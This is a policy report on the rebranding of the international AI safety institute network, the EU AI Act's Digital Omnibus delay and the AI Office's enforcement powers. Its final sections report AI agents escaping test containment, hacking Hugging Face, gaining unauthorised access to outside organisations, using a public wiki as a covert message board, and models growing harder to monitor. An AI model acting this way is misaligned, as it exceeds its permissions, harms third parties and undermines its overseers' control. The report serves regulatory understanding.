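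Elicitation matters for safety as well as adoption, because a tester who skips it may wrongly conclude from poor prompts that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But the guide does not cover red-teaming, agents, uplift studies or tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). Evaluators need these methods most when they study misuse and loss of control. The members explained that new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. They promised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that their next guidance would pay particular attention to agents.

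Some of the Network's older work now appears under its new name. Australia's industry department uses the new name on its two pages about the 2025 tests, including *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), and updated both pages in June 2026. Canada's page with the 2024 mission statement still had the old name in the summer of 2026, probably because the page reproduces a historical text.

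### Retreat, or a more accurate label

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, see the renamings as part of a retreat. They group the British and American changes with the shift in the themes of the international AI summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They accept that each change had its own cause, but argue that all of them moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium. The National (2026) reported that the new name was meant "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordination "increasingly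 nominal".

A related argument is that the members gave up the word "safety" to keep the United States inside. The evidence is circumstantial. The United States did stay, and *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, counts its membership among Washington's AI safety measures. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American center said it took part because it wanted practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Officials would have found it harder to defend membership of a network of "safety institutes" in those terms. NIST also credited the center with founding the Network in November 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. But Britain had its own reasons to want the change,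 so American membership may have been a side benefit.

Others think "measurement" just describes what the members do. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, a summary by a civil-society project, presents the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation of capabilities and risks. The first joint test supports this view, since it was a measurement exercise under a safety label. Cooperation on methods has also continued. The July guide builds on a NIST draft and refers readers to a joint paper by the British and American bodies on analysing test logs. "Nominal" is therefore too strong a word for the Network's written guidance, though it fits the joint tests.

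If only the name changed, the members should eventually run another joint test of a serious risk and extend their guidance to cover agents and propensity. If the Network has retreated, its guidance will remain limited to general benchmarks and its members will move their work on dangerous capabilities elsewhere. If the United States returned to joint testing under the new name, that would suggest the word "safety" had been an obstacle.

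So far the evidence suggests that the Network has retreated but most of its members have not. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before release and for AI to remain under human control. The group included Australia, Canada, the EU and Singapore, but not the United States, Britain, France or Japan (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November, Canada, France, Japan and Britain signed a separate declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists loss of control among the risks that a common evaluation framework should address.

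At least seven of the Network's ten members have therefore signed one or both of these texts, and the United States has signed neither. The signatures show that most members are willing to discuss safety and control in texts that do not need American agreement. But they signed after the summer's incidents with AI agents had changed the debate, so the signatures do not show what the members thought in December 2025.

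The Paris signatories also gave the Network a possible way to return to testing for serious risks. They recognised its role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They want a shared public repository too, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. If the Network took on that work, it would go well beyond the July guide.

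### Safety and security in other languages

English names can mislead readers about bodies in other countries, because French uses "sécurité" for both safety and security. The full French name of France's INESIA ends in "la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", which the British institute translates as "Security". Canada's institute has the same phrase in its French name but uses "Safety" in its English one. Readers therefore cannot tell from a French title alone whether a body focuses more on malfunctioning models or on hackers. A French minister could also copy Britain's change of focus without changing the body's name.

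Japanese and Korean distinguish safety from security more clearly. The Japanese institute's name contains "sēfuti", a loanword from English, and the Korean institute's contains "anjeon", the ordinary word for safety. Computer security is usually "sekyuriti" in Japanese and "boan" in Korean. The Japanese press also uses "anzen", the ordinary Japanese word for safety, for both bodies. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), a report on their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, is an example. Either government would need a different word to rename its institute as Britain did, and neither has adopted one.

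### Who kept the word

| Word in the English name, late 2026 | Bodies | Change since founding |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, Kenya | None |
| "Security" | Britain | Replaced "Safety" in February 2025 |
| "Security" | France | None |
| Neither | United States | Dropped "Safety" in June 2025 |
| Neither | EU AI Office | None; never had either word |
| Neither | The Network | Dropped "Safety" in December 2025 |

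Australia founded its AI Safety Institute after Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, but still used "safety" in the name. The institute contributed to the Network's July guide, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

The bodies' names are a poor guide to their work. Britain had already dropped "safety" from its institute's name when the institute helped lead the July 2025 test of agents, and the institute has since expanded its research on loss of control. The United States dropped the word a month before the test and did not take part. The EU's AI Office never had "safety" in its name, but it helped run the cybersecurity tests.

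Singapore's institute kept "safety" in its name, but its case for testing is close to that of the renamed Network. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing whole applications as well as the models inside them, because trust in the applications is "crucial to confident adoption". This is still useful safety work, since people encounter the risks of AI through applications. Canada's institute also kept "safety", and its paper for the Network, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), deals partly with a security problem. It supports openness about methods, but recommends withholding sensitive material from chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests if it could help attackers.

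Whether Canada says "safety" or "security" also seems to depend on its partners. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met like-minded ministers to strengthen cooperation on "AI safety". A month later Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 "Science of AI Safety Partnership" as an "AI security partnership", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The renewed partnership includes sharing sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so the next joint test by members of the Network could take place outside the Network.

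## The campaign to delay the EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

In 2025 companies and governments asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, the law behind the AI Office's mandate. In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Most of the dispute was about "high-risk" systems. The Act uses this term for AI used in sensitive decisions, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or approving loans, and for AI that performs a safety function in regulated products. National authorities supervise most of these systems. The duties on general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office supervises, started earlier.

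### The Draghi report and the liability proposal

Competitiveness was a priority for the European Commission before anyone proposed a pause. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, to write a report on it, which was published in September 2024. As the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) summarises it, Draghi warned that "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" could hold back EU companies, and criticised unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he found both laws' ambitions praiseworthy but feared that their complexity would hurt European industry's work on AI. The Commission followed in January 2025 with a roadmap called the Competitiveness Compass, which the Commission's *The Draghi report* (2025) presents as a response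 to his findings.

The Commission then dropped a planned AI law, a directive it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble, even though the timing of the announcement looked suspicious, coming just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, as the Parliament's *AI liability directive* records, although Poland still wanted to work on it. The withdrawal shows that the Commission would drop an AI proposal with little support, which is easier than reopening a law already in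 force.

### Who asked for a pause

A "stop the clock" law postpones dates in an earlier law. The EU had already used one for its rules on corporate sustainability, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) noted. On 6 June 2025, Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, suggested doing the same for parts of the AI Act (Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*). The Czech government wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

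Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to call for a pause (Privacy Daily, *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025). He objected that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. He said that keeping to the timetable could "lead to Europe falling behind technologically" (Biometric Update, *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*).

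Business groups made similar demands. CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, asked for a temporary suspension (Stieffatre, *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). The US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish plan the day Poland presented it. Dozens of European startups and investors, including the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable, signed a separate letter. Sifted reported that Johannes Schildt, founder of the health company Kry, began drafting it shortly after Kristersson spoke out.

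The best-known letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Nearly 60 executives and heads of associations signed it. Their companies included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, TotalEnergies, the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker. Most of the companies mainly use AI or build it into their products, but a few, such as Mistral, develop general-purpose models.

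The signatories wanted a two-year pause for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that companies were still waiting for guidelines and standards, and that the code of practice for general-purpose models had not been published, although the duties for those models would begin in August 2025. They also wanted time for "further simplification of the new rules", so the pause was partly a way to get a lighter law.

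### The refusal and the proposal

On 4 July 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected calls to delay the AI Act, telling journalists, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period" (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). Parliament and the member states had written the deadlines into law, and the Commission had to enforce them.

The rest of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) was less firm. Regnier said a simplification package would follow later that year. A journalist asked about an interview in which Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had reportedly promised companies a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist added that nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026. Regnier replied that "they will be ready when they will be ready". Virkkunen had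 already said in early June that the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were late. So the Commission had refused to ignore the existing deadlines, but it could still propose new ones.

Draghi joined the campaign on 16 September, calling the Act "a source of uncertainty" (Kroet and Genovese (2025)). Unlike the companies, he wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, and said the first rules had taken effect "without major complications", according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. Six days later a Commission official, Yvo Volman, ruled out an "overall moratorium" while addressing a parliamentary committee, as reported in Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), but his statement still allowed for a partial delay.

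By then more governments had come to support the idea. Denmark, which took over the Council presidency from Poland in July, supported pausing parts of the Act (Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). On 18 November the French and German digital ministers both backed a delay at a summit in Berlin (Armangau and Genovese's 2025 *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). France's Anne Le Hénanff said that uncertainty about the Act was slowing European innovation while the United States and China led the race. Germany's Karsten Wildberger preferred to "first build the products" and then look closely at whether they were safe. New standards would not resolve that objection, because Wildberger was questioning whether risky systems should be checked in advance.

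The Commission presented its proposal the next day, as part of a wider package on digital rules. The high-risk duties would begin once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### The negotiation in 2026

Many governments disliked a start date that depended on a later Commission decision. By February 2026 the Council presidency had replaced it with fixed dates, and 21 member states sent written comments on the new draft. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark agreed with fixed dates and Ireland called them essential for legal certainty. Denmark also wanted the Commission to publish its guidance at least six months before the duties began, since companies would gain little from a later deadline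 if the guidance was late too.

Spain had proposed using the omnibus to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Ireland supported a ban that also covered child sexual abuse material. Belgium agreed with Spain's aim but did not want it to hold up the omnibus, and Finland warned that new bans would push adoption closer to August 2026. Without an agreement by then, the original high-risk rules would have taken effect.

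Estonia questioned the case for simplification. The draft referred to "certain implementation challenges", and Estonia asked the presidency to specify them. It also objected to a change in the rules on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI responsibly. The draft would have moved responsibility for it from companies to governments and the Commission, which would merely encourage training. Estonia argued that AI literacy was necessary for competitiveness, and that governments should support companies in this work instead of taking it over. The final law is close to that position. Companies keep a duty, though a weaker one, and public authorities must help them.

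Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. It accepted the plan to extend relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, but only "where appropriate while safeguarding the overarching objectives" of the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a table comparing the negotiating positions, shows that the Commission and the Council had not included this condition. The final text includes it.

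Negotiators expected a deal in late April but could not agree on products already covered by EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. It took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where another EU law protects people at least as well. In the table, this second power is explained only in the draft agreement, so it was probably a late compromise.

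Parliament approved the deal on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. That was only six days before the old deadline, so Finland's worry about timing was reasonable.

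### What changed for companies

Summaries of the drafts do not reliably describe the final law. For example, Armangau and Genovese reported from a leaked draft that the labelling of AI-generated content would be delayed until 2027, but the final delay is shorter and covers only older systems. The table below follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus. "Small mid-caps" are companies that are too big to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but are not yet large.

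| Duty or rule | AI Act of 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking, or machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those on the market before 2 August |
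| AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level among staff | Take measures to support it, with no specific level to guarantee |
| Simplified technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps as well |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises | All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises |
| Lower ceiling on fines | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps as well, except for banned practices |
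| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

A company breaks the new bans if it sells a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the bans only if they set out to make the images.

Some of the relief is permanent. The omnibus narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI used only for convenience or to improve a product's performance no longer makes the product high-risk, unless a failure would endanger people. Companies that consider a system exempt from the high-risk rules must still document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, but they have to supply less information.

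The new dates also extend an exemption in the 2024 Act, which originally had a much earlier cut-off. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its maker significantly changes the design. A company can now launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell further copies of the unchanged tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Tools intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. For people who apply for jobs or loans at private companies, the effective delay may therefore be much longer than 16 months.

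### The rules that kept their dates

The duties on general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025 with no grace period, as King & Spalding (2025) reported. The companies had asked for a pause on these duties too, but they did not get one, and the omnibus left the start date unchanged. Developers have to document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. This is the part of the Act most relevant to AI safety. The AI Office's power to enforce these duties began a year after the duties themselves, as planned, and the omnibus widened the Office's supervision of some AI systems.

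The Omnibus also kept the original bans, in force since February 2025. It kept the transparency rules of August 2026 too, but gave older systems four extra months for watermarking (COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025, is now weaker, so an online guide to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is nearly, but not entirely, right to conclude that "nothing already in force was rolled back".

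### Missing standards or successful lobbying

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these into technical specifications. Following the standards gives a company a legal presumption of compliance. Supporters of the delay argued that without the standards, each company would have to work out for itself what the law requires, pay for its own solution, and perhaps pay again to replace it when the standards appear, an expense small firms can least afford.

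The evidence supports much of this. The omnibus attributes the delay partly to late standards and guidance, and partly to governments' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities. If the standards had arrived in the summer of 2026, as the journalist at the July briefing expected, and companies had then needed a year, the duties would have begun in the summer of 2027. The date for sensitive uses is only a few months later. The EU also left unchanged the duties for which companies already had guidance. Developers of general-purpose models had received their code of practice in July 2025, and most major developers signed it. The result is much closer to what Draghi asked for than to the two-year pause on everything that the companies requested in their letter.

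But the EU weakened the literacy duty and lowered the maximum fines for small mid-caps because of the campaign for lighter regulation, not because standards were late. The ministers in Berlin also talked more about the race with America and China than about standards.

Opponents of the delay thought it would reward companies for lobbying. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which studies corporate influence on the EU, accused the Commission of putting fundamental rights at risk "in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests". Some members of Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that large technology companies had stalled on compliance while spending record sums on lobbying. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, accepted a delay but warned that the law could lose the momentum it needs if the delay was long.

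The order of events gives the critics some support. The standards were already known to be late in July 2025, but the Commission proposed a delay only in November, after support had spread from a few governments to France and Germany. But it had been considering a postponement since June, and any proposal takes months to prepare. The campaign may have brought the proposal forward or made it broader, but it is less likely to have been the only cause, since the missing standards would have been a problem anyway. The bans on sexual images also show that negotiators were willing to add rules.

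The critics' other claim, that the delay leaves people unprotected, is harder to dismiss. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to a tool that rejects job applicants, but its maker does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. The governments that voted for the delay are partly to blame, because they set up their own authorities late and then accepted that lateness as a reason to postpone companies' duties. They also gave themselves another year to open "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision. Ireland asked the others to consider a German suggestion for more time to set up national supervisors, or a pause before the Commission took action against late governments, but the final text kept the deadline for setting up supervisors. The civil-society group CDT had warned in 2025 of a "vicious circle" in which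 talk of a pause leads governments to put off naming their authorities. The fixed dates remove one excuse for waiting, but governments and standards bodies could still miss them, and companies could then make the same argument for another delay.

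## The EU AI Office's wider powers inside a simplified law

The omnibus gave companies more time to comply but also expanded what the AI Office supervises. The Office can now compel developers to do things that the British and American institutes can only request. How much these powers improve safety depends on the Office's staff and budget, and on what else the Commission wants from it.

### Two jobs from the first day

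The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the Office before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. The Office's main job was to implement and enforce the Act. It was to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, and investigate possible breaches of the rules.

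The same decision also directed the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that would make the EU more competitive and help its economy grow. The Office was also to work with startups and follow the AI market. The Commission called promoting AI and addressing its risks a "twin objective". Competitiveness has therefore been part of the Office's mandate since January 2024, more than a year before the campaign to pause the Act.

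The decision did not make the Office independent or give it its own budget. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and follows that department's annual plan. Its officials were to come from within the department, and the money for other staff and running costs from Digital Europe, an EU programme that funds digital technology. From the start, enforcement has had to compete with the promotion of AI for staff and money.

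In May 2024 Cynthia Kroet of Euronews reported that the Commission was building the Office out of an existing AI unit, under Lucilla Sioli. The Commission planned five units with 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. According to EUbusiness, the AI safety unit was to identify the systemic risks of very capable models, study ways to reduce them, and work on evaluation and testing. The regulation and compliance unit was to help with investigations and administer sanctions. The robotics unit funds research and development.

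Within about a year the Office had added a sixth unit, for health and life sciences. This unit, the only one added since the founding, works on promoting AI. The description of the Office's mission had also come to put more emphasis on supporting industry. *The European AI Office*, a page on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, describes the mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future". The Office kept its enforcement tasks, though it had no power to enforce the model rules at that time anyway.

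### Which models carry systemic risk

All general-purpose models on the EU market come under the Office, but the strictest duties apply only to those with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The 2024 text of the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

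Computing power is only a rough guide, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less training. The Commission can therefore also designate a smaller model, using criteria such as its number of parameters, training data size and number of registered users.

A panel of outside scientists can start this process by sending the Office an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree to the alert, which has to include reasons and relevant facts. The Office can then ask the developer for information, evaluate the model or request measures, and the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the Office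 could enforce anything against developers.

Once a model is in the group, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act states these duties in a few general sentences. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns them into steps companies can follow. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

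Under that chapter, developers must always consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The British institute studies similar risks, but the American center's 2025 mandate includes nothing comparable.

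A developer that signs the Code starts by writing a framework stating how much risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model, compares the results with the limits it has set, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Before releasing the model, it prepares a report for the AI Office. In many cases it must also let independent outsiders test the model. The Office has held a workshop on how to judge such testers, which led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

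Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties. The omnibus weakened the Code slightly by removing the Commission's power under the 2024 Act to approve a code in a formal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The reasons given were that codes have "limited legal effect" and that approval was not strictly necessary. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission and the member states have judged adequate.

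The larger weakness is that developers do most of the assessing themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build up the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company has used and how its models scored. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the letter, whose signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

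### From a question to a fine

The Office normally begins with informal talks. If these are not enough, it can formally request documents and information. It can then evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and the developer must give access. If the evaluation reveals a problem, the Commission can order corrective measures, up to a recall of the model.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the developer before issuing an order. During this dialogue, the developer can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding. Cornelißen also notes that the Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer or refusing access, as well as for breaking the main rules. Developers therefore face legal risk from their first reply to the Commission.

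The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission's regulation on procedures for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers how developers must provide technical access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. These rules are necessary because a company would probably challenge any large fine in court, and a procedural mistake could be enough for it to win.

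### What the omnibus added

Until 2026 the Office mainly supervised AI models. A model is the trained program underneath an AI system, which is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot. The 2024 Act let the Office supervise a system only if the same company had made both the system and its model. The omnibus extends this to cases where the two were made by different companies in the same corporate group, and to AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It also gives the Office sole responsibility for supervising these systems, so national authorities cannot open their own cases against the makers.

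The member states kept a long list of exceptions, which the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* sets out.

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Chatbot or other product from the company, or corporate group, that made the model | AI Office |
| AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Product that an unrelated company builds on someone else's model | National authority |
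| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | National authority |
| Certain high-risk uses, and AI for police, border control, courts or financial institutions | National authority |
| AI that EU institutions use themselves | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The exceptions leave national governments with many of the decisions that affect people's rights most directly, such as those of police and courts. The Office supervises the mass-market products of the largest AI companies. ChatGPT is the clearest example, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, and the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

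For these systems, the Office gains the power to inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments, and impose fines and periodic penalties that grow until the company complies. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates both the exclusive responsibility and these powers to 2 August 2026, the same day as the powers over models.

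The Office can also set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for startups and other smaller firms. A sandbox is a service to companies, but regulators can also use it to learn how new products work before they reach the public. Its effect on enforcement will depend on who runs it. If the Office moves engineers from the safety unit to advise startups, it will have fewer people to examine the most capable models.

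Giving the Office exclusive responsibility has a similar trade-off. A company no longer has to deal with up to 27 national authorities that might interpret the law differently, and a small country no longer has to take on OpenAI or Google alone. But if the Office is too busy to act on a system, no other AI Act authority can act against its maker. Under the EU's final text, a national authority can ask the Office to take up a case. The Office then has four months to agree or explain why it won't, which is a long time when developers release several new models a year.

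The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess their risks, and the omnibus makes those assessments the starting point. The Office may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has recommended that the Office and the Commission's platform team connect their risk assessments, but the restriction on sharing information will make this harder in individual cases.

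The Office also cannot yet make full use of its new powers over AI systems, because most duties on high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or later. Until then, it can mainly enforce the bans, the transparency rules and the weakened duty on AI literacy. Its powers over models are not limited in this way, because the duties on models already apply.

### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler called the earlier approach "very cooperative" and found that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for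 whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

More than 30 developers received requests in this first round, with one set of questions on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, so the round looks like a general check on compliance, although it came only weeks after serious incidents at the leading laboratories.

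In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

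The Commission confirmed the requests in November. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it described the events as "loss-of-control incidents". The Office had asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security as a result. The scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and self-improving AI systems. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

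This is the best evidence so far of how the Office uses its mandate. It insisted on formal answers about the risk that is hardest to justify investigating as ordinary security work. A regulator interested mainly in competitiveness could have kept to the copyright questions or accepted the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But by late November the signatories of the open letter were still urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to remove models from the market and impose fines. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was doing the known hands-on testing of new frontier models at EU level. By September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and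 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

Outsiders can check very little of this record. Virkkunen did not name OpenAI or Anthropic when she spoke about the requests in October. Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before the company confirmed it in public. Without the report's date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty or whether the Office was right to accept the report.

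### The gap before release

It is not certain that the Act covers the incidents, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption puts such cases out of the Office's reach. However, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, so the basic scope of the power is open to different readings.

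The exemption made sense when a model's main danger came from its users, because engineers could test an unfinished model without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. It makes less sense for agents that can break out during a test and attack another company, which exposes the public to the model before the law applies.

The Office seems to have designed its questions with this problem in mind. It asked what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed in their general risk assessments and security practices, which the law already requires of both companies for the models they sell in the EU. If an agent escaped because of weak containment that the company also relies on for released models, the exemption would probably protect the company less. But the Office would still struggle to act against a company whose dangerous model never reached the market. Legislators designed the law before such incidents,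 and the omnibus did not fix this weakness.

### Stronger powers and too few people

The EU arguably strengthened its AI Office while loosening the law around it, even though the campaign for simpler rules offered an excuse to weaken the Office. The omnibus kept frontier developers' duties in force while postponing other duties, and it gave the Office, which supervises those developers, inspection powers and a wider remit.

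The main objection is that the Office has too few people for the work. Pisonero Hernández, citing Virkkunen's reply to Parliament, reported that fewer than a third of its staff work in the safety unit, though most of that unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety and compliance units, which handle enforcement, together make up about half of the Office, if Politis' count of 71 is right. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and, unlike the Office, does not have to defend fines in court.

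The New York Times reported in September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition to the Commission. But it came less than two months after the powers took effect, which is early to judge a regulator that must give companies time to answer.

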